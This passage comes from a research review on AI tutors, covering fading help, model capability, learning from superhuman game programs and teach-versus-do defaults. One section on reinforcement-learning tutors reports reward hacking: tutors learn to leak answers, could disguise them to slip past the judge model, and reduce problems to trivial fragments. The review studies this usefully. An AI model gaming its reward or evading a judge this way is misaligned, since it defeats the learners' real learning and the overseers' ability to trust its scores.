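People put in about as much effort with the adjusting tutor as with the one that only asked questions, and they were less frustrated. Hou and colleagues also report that the adjusting tutor gave away the full answer in 6.1% of sessions, compared with 16.0% for the question-only tutor and 59.5% for the answering tutor.

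The last of those percentages is not comparable with the others. The answering tutor's figure counts every session in which it wrote a complete program, while the figures for the other two count only sessions in which a safety rule released help because the learner was giving up or had already needed many rounds of help. The adjusting tutor wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did, but it asked learners to make the decisions first. The researchers didn't test learners afterwards, so it is unknown whether they learned more from this.

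The evaluation gives some evidence about how a tutor should read a learner's messages. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions when the tutor reduced its help, only 282 of which followed an answer to the tutor's question. They counted a reduction as a mistake if the tutor later had to make the decision for the learner. This happened for 29% of open decisions when the learner's message was about the right decision, and 40% when it was about something else.

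How much the learner wrote mattered less. The tutor later had to make 30% of the decisions after the learner gave a full explanation, but only 20% after a short claim that everything was fine. A tutor that counts long messages as progress is therefore likely to misjudge a careful answer about the wrong decision. But counting how often the tutor has to decide can also overstate a learner's success, because someone who says "it's fine" and never asks again counts as a success even if they misunderstood.

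In a rare long-term test of withdrawing help in a physical skill, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *From Scaffolding to Internalization*) taught cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) with a sensor-equipped dummy and a headset. The headset showed learners how fast and deep they were pressing, and the dummy changed its resistance to guide them. Twelve learners had full guidance in all three rounds of practice, while another twelve had less with each round.

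The learners whose guidance had faded scored lower straight after practice but higher 30 days later, when everyone worked without guidance. A researcher who had tested them only on the first day would have preferred the wrong method. Each group had only 12 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and learning to press at the right depth may differ from learning algebra.

### Which rules have evidence of lasting learning

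These experiments suggest four rules for designing an AI tutor, but researchers have tested only some of them after a delay and without help.

| Rule | Result soon after practice | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Have the learner try first | Rotter and colleagues: better than constant access, no better than no AI | None |
| Step in after an error | Kotalwar and colleagues: no detectable difference | Oreopoulos and colleagues: 3 points higher after a week, possibly chance |
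| Have the learner complete the corrected step | Asher and colleagues: 0.24 SD higher on practised skills | None |
| Withdraw help as the learner improves | Dong and colleagues: lower scores in CPR | Dong and colleagues: higher scores in CPR after 30 days |

Withdrawing help has the best evidence of lasting benefit, partly because adaptive fading also did well a week later in the German geometry experiment. But neither experiment on withdrawing help used a language model. The evidence for the other rules is closer to what AI tutors do, but it is short-term or inconclusive.

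Following the rules also takes time. The Socratic tutor nearly doubled practice time, and the AI in Tennessee left students less time for the second exercise. In a lesson of fixed length, conversation with a tutor helps only if students learn more from it than from the extra problems they could have done.

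## Does a more capable model make a better tutor?

The experiments on tutoring methods changed what the tutor did and kept the underlying model the same. Developers can instead keep the method and swap in a stronger model, which is much less work. This helps students learn more if the tutor had been giving wrong answers, but perhaps not if it had been giving right answers too soon.

### The arguments on each side

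A stronger model makes fewer mistakes. In the Turkish experiment, GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right, and students can't learn a sound method from a wrong solution. Accuracy has improved a lot since then. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 correctly answered only 14% of the questions on statics (the study of forces in structures at rest) in a set from a civil engineering exam. In the paper's own tests, the best model solved 97% of 200 problems on trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs.

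A stronger model should also be better at working out why a student went wrong, explaining the same idea in algebra, in a drawing and with numbers, and writing an exercise that targets a particular mistake. Both strong and weak models will keep answering a question even if a student asks it ten times.

Ratings of tutors' replies support some of this. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared parts of human and AI tutoring conversations without knowing which were which, and most rated the AI at least as good as the humans on several measures. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that some models scored close to expert tutors on the quality of their replies to students' mistakes, while Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, scored about as low as novice tutors.

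One reason to doubt that a more capable model makes a better tutor is that people who know a subject well can misjudge what beginners find hard. The education researchers Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino, who called this the expert blind spot, reported in 2003 that trainee teachers who had studied more maths were more likely to think pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems. Pupils often find the word problems easier. Suppose a waiter earned £81 in a six-hour shift, including £45 in tips, and a pupil has to find the hourly wage. Many beginners would subtract the tips and divide by six, but would not know how to start on 6x + 45 = 81. A language model could easily have the same blind spot, since people who already understood algebra wrote most of the textbooks and solutions it learned from.

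Companies also train their models to solve problems and to please users. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (*The Assistance Dilemma*, 2026) point out that this training usually rewards each reply for being immediately helpful. A question that helps the student only three messages later therefore gets little reward.

Students may also be more tempted to ask for the answer when a model is better at solving problems, because the answer is more likely to be right. Nobody has measured this directly. In China, the loss in exam performance among students who used chatbots shrank between 2023 and 2025, while the chatbots were improving quickly. If the temptation did grow, something else more than offset its effect on exam performance.

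### How direct assistants are by default

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, measured how much of the work an assistant does when nobody has told it to teach. They studied 203 students in an introductory AI course at an American university in 2024 and 2025. The students could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for their programming assignments, and its only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. A program sorted 14,637 of its replies by how much help they gave:

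| Type of reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| A complete solution | 55.2% |
| An explanation the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Little or no help with the task | 2.2% |
| A prompt to think or try | 2.0% |
| A hint | 0.3% |

The true share of complete solutions was probably higher. When Lee and colleagues checked 300 replies by hand, they found that the program had wrongly labeled 57 solutions as explanations and only 9 explanations as solutions.

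The students took three exams without AI. Lee and colleagues tried to predict each exam score from the student's earlier results and the kinds of message the student had sent. Adding the average directness of the replies explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in scores, which could be chance. For the third exam, the link was in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence that directness does no harm, because nearly every student got very direct help, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with.

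### Solving and teaching as separate skills

Several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, now score solving and teaching separately. Apostolakis and colleagues tested 13 models on truss problems, then had them check student solutions written by a program. Some solutions contained one planted error. Others were correct, but the student insisted they were wrong, claimed that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with them, and demanded to know where the mistake was.

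| Task | Worst model on this task | Best model on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 64.5% | 97.0% |
| Find the planted error | 90.4% | 100% |
| Wrongly reject correct work on a problem the model had itself solved | 50.0% | 1.6% |

The leading models did all of this almost perfectly. Among the other models, problem-solving skill only partly predicted which ones would reject correct work. A model that solves most problems can therefore still harm students, especially those who doubt a correct answer and need a reliable tutor. The near-perfect error detection is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers planted only two kinds of error in otherwise tidy work, and real students' work is messier.

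Extra training in maths does not necessarily help a model teach it. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model. The general-purpose version did better in tutoring conversations than the version tuned for maths.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had four sizes of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model tutor a simulated student, which was another language model. The student tried each problem before and after the conversation.

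| Tutor model (size in billions of parameters) | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 points | 35% |
| 7 | 11 points | 29% |
| 14 | 29 points | 42% |
| 72 | 39 points | 61% |

The largest model seemed to help most, but it also gave away the most solutions, which must account for some of the improvement.

Newer models give solutions away much less often. In a similar test by Macina and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the solution away in 93% of conversations, compared with 9% for the recent Qwen3.8-27B and 5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 93% is not comparable with the 29%, because the two teams used different models to judge what counted as giving a solution away. A stronger model therefore doesn't have to give more solutions away, since that depends on how its maker trains it.

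How well a model tutors also depends on its instructions. Macina and colleagues tested four general-purpose models on TutorMoments, a benchmark built from transcripts of real tutoring, which includes a score from 0 to 1 for how far the tutor pushes the student to reason rigorously. The models scored between 0.31 and 0.48 with a plain prompt, and between 0.60 and 0.92 when the prompt stated the benchmark's criteria. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest both times. Every model gained more from the better prompt than the gap between the best and worst models with the plain one. The gain overstates how much the tutoring improved, because the better prompt described what the judge would look for. But the three commercial models ended well above the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that stronger models can make better use of advice on how to teach.

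### Training a model to teach

Developers can also build the advice into the model. The simplest way is to train it to imitate conversations in which a tutor taught well, but this can weaken the model's existing abilities. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 this way, its score on a standard maths test fell from 75% to 66%.

Another way is to have experts, or models standing in for them, compare two possible replies, and to train the model to write more like the ones they prefer. This takes a lot of expert time, and it rewards replies that look like good teaching, whether or not anyone learns from them.

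Reinforcement learning can aim at the result instead. The model holds thousands of conversations with a simulated student, each conversation earns a score called the reward, and training makes whatever led to high rewards more common. If the reward is the student's later success, nobody has to specify in advance which teaching moves are good. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used this reward:

reward = share of the student's later attempts that are right − penalty if a judge rejects the conversation

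The judge is another language model, which rejects conversations where the tutor gave the answer away or was unhelpful. In later attempts, the student works on the same problem and can still see the conversation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that good coaching leads to 60% of later attempts being right, while stating the answer leads to 95%. With no penalty, the tutor's reward is 0.60 for coaching and 0.95 for stating the answer. A penalty of 0.75 lowers the reward for stating the answer to 0.20 when the judge notices. But if the judge notices only a share *q* of the time, the average reward for stating the answer is 0.95 − 0.75*q*, which is above 0.60 whenever *q* is below 0.47. A tutor that could disguise its answers well enough to get just over half of them past the judge would therefore get a higher average reward for stating answers than for coaching.

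The real tutor learned to leak the answer when training didn't penalize it for doing so. It gave the solution away in 29% of conversations before training, 90% after training with no penalty, and 11% after training with a penalty of 0.75. But with that penalty, the simulated student's success rate rose by 25 points instead of 36. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also found tutors reducing a problem to a fragment such as "2+3=?", which lets the student supply the answer without working anything out.

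Macina and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to tell. Their method, called EDUARDO, tests the simulated student on a new problem that needs the same steps. A lesson on 3(x − 2) = x + 8 might lead to a test on 4(x − 1) = x + 11, where knowing that x was 7 is no use. During the test, the program also hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student sees only its own side of the conversation. When the student improves, the reward is based on this gain:

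gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

If the student's success rate rises from 40% to 55%, the gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25, or a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. A conversation gets a penalty instead if the tutor makes a false statement or hands over the solution, however well the student does.

The new test did not make that last rule unnecessary. When Macina and colleagues removed the penalties, their smallest tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, while the student's gain hardly changed (0.23 instead of 0.25). The simulated student did about as well whether it had worked out the solution or copied it, because either way the steps were in its own messages, which it could still see during the test. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not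 discourage it.

A person who copies a solution misses the practice, but the simulated student loses nothing by copying, because its underlying model never changes and it "learns" only by having useful text in its context. This reward therefore cannot detect bypassing, which is the main harm in the trials with real students. People who already know that handing over solutions harms learning have to add the penalty for it.

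The same experiment shows how training can accidentally remove a good teaching method. The EDUARDO tutors increased the share of their moves that asked the student to justify a step from 9% to 22%, without being told to, but they stopped setting independent work altogether. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so gradually withdrawing help (fading) never had time to show a benefit.

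Simulated students cause other problems. *DICE* (2026) tested models of three sizes as the student and chose the middle one, because the smallest solved too few problems to show whether tutoring helped and the largest had too little left to learn. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) argues that scaffolding benchmarks assume a real conversation in which both sides want to resolve the student's difficulty. Many of the Tennessee students who typed "idk" to Khanmigo did not want to resolve theirs, and a tutor trained only on cooperative partners has not been trained to handle students like them.

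Even so, training can make up for much of a smaller model's disadvantage. On one set of maths dialogues, an automatic scorer rated the smallest EDUARDO tutor's reply above the human teacher's 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring, it rated its own replies and those of another Gemini model above EDUARDO's. Because these automatic scorers disagree, only tests on people can settle which tutor is better.

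### The same instructions on different models

*StudentBench* comes closest to a direct test. It gave 12 AI tutors the same instructions and randomly assigned students to them for an hour of GRE preparation. The models ranged from Gemma 4 31B, an open model that cost 7 cents per session to run, to GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $21.24. Students took a test before the hour and a different one afterwards, without help.

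| Tutor | Gain in test score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, with extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7 to 14.5 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

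The table shows the highest and lowest of the 12 AI tutors and some in between. If all 12 were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about three-quarters of the time (p = .755).

When 51 experienced GRE tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, however, they clearly favoured some models over others, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well. But Opus 5 came tenth of the 12 models for learning. Students gained 13 points with GPT-5.4 mini, even though they disputed the answers to about 11% of the maths problems it set, more than for any other model. These results are a reason to be wary of training tutors on experts' preferences alone, although the experts judged written materials and not the conversations themselves.

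The models may still differ in how well they teach. Students gained about 6 points more with tutoring than without it, and a real difference of 2 or 3 points between two models could easily have gone unnoticed. Students tutored by more expensive models tended to gain slightly more, but with only 12 tutors that could be chance.

The test also suited the weaker models. GRE maths goes no further than high-school algebra, geometry and data analysis, which even a small model now handles fairly well. Every tutor received the student's wrong answers alongside the correct ones, which made diagnosis easier. This study and the Turkish experiment suggest that accuracy matters a great deal until a model can reliably do what it teaches, and much less after that.

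Stronger models can also be slower. GPT-5.5 Pro took a median of 31 seconds to reply and GPT-5.4 mini took 2, and students sent the slower model fewer than half as many messages. In the maths sessions, students who sent more messages also got more practice problems right, and those students gained more. Slower replies might therefore have cancelled some of the stronger models' advantage, but reply time was not linked to learning across the 12 tutors.

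### What nobody has tested

*StudentBench* tested its students, all adults, as soon as the hour ended. No study seems to have run the same tutoring design on weaker and stronger models and then tested people weeks later, or to have done so with children. *StudentBench* also doesn't show whether a stronger model tempts students to ask for answers, because it instructed every tutor not to give them.

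Delayed tests are rare in research on AI tutors generally. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies published up to the end of August 2026:

| What the study included | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Some judgement of teaching quality, beyond whether answers were right | 77 |
| An explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge or state of mind | 20 |
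| A tutor that used such an estimate to choose its next step | 14 |
| A measurement of what people learned | 10 |
| A test of transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

Many of these studies tested one component of a tutor and were not designed to measure learning, so the low numbers are not failures. But they mean that a stronger model's supposed advantage in understanding the student has been tested very little. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Borchers and Shou in which language models adapted only weakly to information about a student's errors and skills. They also describe a more encouraging five-month trial in which an AI tutor chose the difficulty of high school students' exercises based on signs of how they were doing. These students did better in a final exam without AI than students who got the exercises in a fixed order. The tutor used reinforcement learning to choose the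 exercises, so the gain is evidence for tailoring exercises to each student, not for using a stronger language model.

The comparison also has not been done in a subject that the stronger model has mastered and the weaker one has not. Greater capability would have the best chance of helping there, provided that people can follow what the model knows. People already have trouble doing this with game programs that beat every human player.

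## Can people learn from AI that surpasses every human expert?

Chess and Go are good places to look for an answer because programs have played both better than any person for years. Professionals may not use these programs during matches, so every match tests unassisted performance. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) compare ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, reached 2,882. The chess program Stockfish is rated 3,641, so Carlsen at his peak would win about 12 games in 1,000 against it.

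A program this strong probably contains chess knowledge that no person has. But some of its moves may work only for a player who can calculate as far ahead as it does, and people would gain little from copying those.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

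The network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each activation. To find a concept, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some worse lines that it had considered, and looked for weights that satisfied this condition at every move:

weighted sum of activations on the preferred line > weighted sum on the worse line

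As an invented example, suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy the condition because the weighted sums are 5 and 3. Other weights would also work, so the researchers looked for the smallest ones that did. This leaves most weights at zero, which keeps the concept simple. One of the real layers had 16,384 activations.

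This method also finds ideas that are useless or already familiar, so the researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
- They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on others, and the researchers compared it with a student that had trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
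- They tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described the concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts passed both tests. Passing the last test shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, so someone may still have had the idea before.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero puts it on g5 first, and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so what looks like a wasted move allows White to give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

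The four players included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without explanations or names for the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
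|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

These percentages come from an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The published version gives the last score as 7 out of 15, which is 47%.

Together the grandmasters solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. Luck alone would rarely produce a rise that large, although the fourth player's gain of one puzzle is very weak evidence of improvement. The group did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

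It is less clear what the grandmasters had learned. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might simply distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, as they had with the machine student. Without that comparison, and with only four players, the experiment is a proof of concept, as they call it.

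The grandmasters didn't learn every idea. One found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn, but missed it in another puzzle on the same concept after the lesson. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their usual strategies more. And the grandmasters saw only ideas that a weaker AlphaZero had been able to learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could learn the many ideas that it couldn't.

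### How professional Go changed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Other superhuman programs became available to everyone in 2017.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the superhuman Go program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. They graded each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's best move. The quality of human play had changed little in 66 years, but rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

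In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of the improvement from 749,190 moves played between 2015 and 2019. Before the public had a superhuman program, a professional's average move lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move. Afterwards this loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. Professionals also made fewer serious errors, and their moves matched the program's first choice more often.

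Almost any professional could use the new programs, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar players without AI. Something else could have improved their play, but AI is a much simpler explanation, because any other cause would have had to arrive at the same time as the programs, after decades of little progress, and make people play more like the programs.

Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' opening moves. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, as one would expect if they had. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

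- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice. These moves also got better, although nobody could have copied them from KataGo's best line.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the records contained. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- When an opponent departed from KataGo's best line, the player's next move also tended to be better than before 2016.

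Memorised sequences can't explain all of this. Players may still have memorised smaller patterns, such as a good exchange in one corner, and learned to recognise them on an unfamiliar board. Recognising a good exchange is less than understanding why it works, but it is still a skill they could use without AI.

Professionals also became more willing to experiment. They left known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves were better than before. Until 2016, moves that created a new sequence were worse on average than other moves, but afterwards this difference shrank by about 85%.

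Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller change. The study covered 118,348 games between people since 1600, and AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in how players opened. However, Beheim compared only the first two moves, where players have few sensible choices, so later opening moves may have changed more.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call tension in whole games. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of the board, added a stone at random, and recorded which predictions changed together. Tension is high when many unsettled areas depend on one another, so a move in one corner affects the fighting in others. Tension in professional games has risen to near the level of a strong Go program.

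The timing doesn't fit the paper's title very well. Tension began to rise after 2008, eight years before any program beat a top professional. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has since settled at a higher level than before. Superhuman AI may have sped up the change, but it can't have started it. Higher tension also doesn't mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce even more. Professionals make more errors as fights build up in the middle of the game, while AI programs' error rates seem to stay low. Players may have adopted a more complicated style without fully learning to handle it.

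### Examples without a teacher

Professional Go players did not improve much from seeing AlphaGo's moves alone, and clearly improved only after they could use AI programs to analyze positions themselves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. From October 2017, players could use open-source programs such as Leela Zero to explore any position. These programs estimated each side's chance of winning and showed how they would reply if the player tried a different move.

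The researchers conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning as well as its actions. By reasoning they mean estimates and possible continuations, not an explanation in words. Professionals may instead have learned from having their own program, which let them check their games and practise as much as they liked. By then they had also had more time to study AlphaGo's games. All three explanations fit the finding that professionals learned little at first from watching a superhuman player.

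Leela Zero is a superhuman source of examples. It can show a good move in almost any position and evaluate as many alternatives as a player wants to try. A superhuman teacher would also find out why a player keeps choosing the wrong move, pick positions that would correct the habit, and let the player try before showing the answer. The game programs in these studies did none of that. In the AlphaZero experiment, people selected the puzzles and the grandmasters had to work out the ideas for themselves. Strong players can do this because they know which alternatives to explore and can relate the answers to thousands of positions they already understand. A beginner who sees that a move lowers the chance of winning by 8 points may not know how to use that information.

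Language models may be able to supply some of the missing teaching. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), models can now explain superhuman moves in English, which should especially help players who can't interpret a list of variations. But the explanation has to give the real reason the move works, and a learner who needs the explanation will have trouble checking that it does. The best test of whether such explanations teach anything is how well people play afterwards without them.

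### Who learns from a stronger program

Chess players trained with machines long before they were superhuman. Commercial chess computers were available in Western Europe from 1977, but in the Soviet Union only after 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this delay to estimate how much the computers helped. Western players improved after 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up after 1989. Only players weaker than the computers of the time benefited, and those with few human opponents nearby gained more.

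Modern Go programs are stronger than any human player, and Choi and colleagues found that professionals at every level improved. Weaker players gained more, as did younger ones, who may have been more willing to trust the programs or better at using them.

These results suggest that superhuman AI should narrow the gap between strong and weak players. Riedl and Bogert found signs of the opposite on Lichess, a free chess website. After any game, players can ask Stockfish to grade every move and show a better one. The researchers followed about 52,000 people, each through up to 50 games against chess bots.

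Players asked for this analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. When Riedl and Bogert adjusted for differences in motivation, they found that analysing either wins or losses had no effect on the accuracy of later play. Before that adjustment, each analysed loss was associated with accuracy 0.05 points higher on a 100-point scale, and each analysed win with accuracy 0.05 points lower. Motivation could explain this pattern because people who study their losses may also do more puzzles or concentrate harder.

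The adjustment is not fully convincing. It relies partly on whether a player had used the analysis before, which assumes that players discover the feature largely by chance. If they tend to discover it when they become keener on chess, the adjustment won't separate the effect of AI from that of keenness. The study still removes the main reason for believing that analysing losses helps, at least for casual players who typically spent a few weeks playing bots, but it does not prove that the analysis is useless.

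Stronger players were more likely to analyse their losses, and they improved about three-quarters more with AI feedback than weaker players did. This comparison doesn't adjust for motivation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement AI caused. Weaker players may have more to learn from a superhuman program but still learn less, because they use it less or in less useful ways. Similarly, students in Tennessee seldom asked Khanmigo for help after making a mistake.

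Riedl and Bogert also found that players who had analysed more games used a narrower range of openings. Across the site, the variety of openings fell after updates that mentioned the analysis feature and rose after other updates. Go professionals, by contrast, left known sequences of moves earlier once they had AI. Casual players may be adopting the program's recommendations, while professionals have the skill to test their own ideas with it.

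### What people can't copy from a superhuman player

People can't learn everything that makes a program strong. When Lichess grades a move, Stockfish can examine up to 1.5 million possibilities. A grandmaster can't learn to search like that, but can learn to provoke a weakness before retreating a bishop.

The best move for a program can therefore be a poor choice for a person. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) reports that the strongest chess programs keep tense positions unresolved for longer than the best grandmasters do. A program can calculate the complications that follow, but a person who copies its decision must find the next ten moves alone, with the clock running. In their earlier paper, Schut and colleagues point out that people who are winning often simplify the game to save energy and reduce risk, whereas AlphaZero's training did not reward it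 for winning quickly.

AlphaZero also learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, whereas people play opponents who get tired and make mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers became worse at exploiting a human opponent's blunders, because playing the computers gave them little practice at it. Training only with a near-perfect partner can therefore leave someone without skills they need against other opponents.

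### From games to proofs

In mathematics and computer science, a superhuman AI's examples would be proofs instead of moves. The studies of chess and Go can't show how much experts would learn from those proofs, but they suggest what would make learning easier or harder.

An expert can check that each line of a proof follows from the one before without understanding the idea behind it. Simplifying the proof is better evidence of understanding, because the expert has to see which steps are unnecessary. So is strengthening it, because the expert has to prove more with the same idea. Doing either is a little like passing a transfer test, but researchers can use AI while they work, so a better proof, unlike a Go match, doesn't measure what they could do without AI.

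In one way, a proof is easier to learn from than a game. AlphaZero's preference for a move rests on a large search and a network that people can't read. A written proof contains every step needed to justify its conclusion, and a reader can spend a month on a single step. But as with any worked example, a reader can accept each step without seeing why anyone would think of that step.

Practising a new idea is much harder in mathematics than in Go or chess. A Go player can change one move, see at once how the chance of winning changes, and repeat this in a hundred other positions. A proof checker can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but it doesn't score half-formed ideas. Schut and colleagues could also produce several chess puzzles for each of AlphaZero's concepts, so the grandmasters could compare examples and then be tested on new ones. A new mathematical idea may come with only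 one theorem as an example, and nobody knows in advance which other problems it will solve.

An AI that taught well could write easier problems that need the same idea, and let the mathematician attempt them before it explained anything. Researchers could also use those problems as a fair test, by giving them to mathematicians who had studied the AI's proof and to equally able ones who had not, and having both groups work without AI.

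## How should an AI assistant decide whether to teach or to do the task?

A mathematician who studies an AI's proof has decided to learn from it, but most people who write to an AI assistant don't say whether they want to learn. Suppose someone pastes in a short Python program that should average a list of exam marks, and writes only "fix this code". The program adds up the marks with a loop that begins `for i in range(1, len(marks))`, then divides by the number of marks. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the loop skips the first mark, and marks of 40, 60 and 80 give an average of 46.7 instead of 60. Changing the 1 to a 0 fixes the program.

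This message could come from a student on a first programming course, an office manager who needs the averages for a meeting at noon, or a trainee who will spend next year reviewing code written by colleagues and AI systems. The manager needs to be told to start the loop at 0. The student would learn more from working out which mark the loop reads first. The trainee has to practise noticing errors that nobody has pointed out. An assistant could ask the trainee to find a list that exposes the fault, such as one with a single mark, which gives an average of 0. It could then ask the trainee to look for anything the correction misses, such as the crash when the list is empty.

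Assistants often compromise by fixing the code and adding a sentence about what was wrong. This helps the manager, who can check that the explanation makes sense. But the student still hasn't corrected anything, and in the fence experiment, explaining people's errors to them did not detectably improve their later scores.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, raises almost this question when it discusses whether an assistant given a coding request should "provide a detailed, explanatory response or simply deliver runnable code". OpenAI set defaults that users can override. To avoid being paternalistic, it made as many of its instructions as possible "guidelines", the weakest kind. Users can override a guideline implicitly, so a remark about an upcoming programming exam could be enough to change how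 the assistant replies.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Understanding and choosing can conflict for the student, because teaching would improve the student's understanding, but the student chose to ask for a fix.

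*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on this conflict. OpenAI does not want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", nor one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise things the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would choose on reflection as "a decision the user has already made". On this reading, an assistant may tell the student that finding the bug would be good practice for the exam, but should not withhold the fix because it expects the student to be grateful later.

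Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a person asking the model to fix code without giving any other information.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. It used to be a list of separate principles, but Anthropic now explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants because it thinks a model needs to understand them to act well. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules. Character and judgement help when a conversation contains clues about the user, but neither approach lets a model determine which of three people typed the same three words.

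### Modes that the user switches on

A simpler solution is to let users say that they want to learn. ChatGPT has had a study mode since July 2025, Google's Gemini has Guided Learning, and Claude has a learning mode. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* describes both the ChatGPT and Claude modes as guiding users to an answer without doing the work for them.

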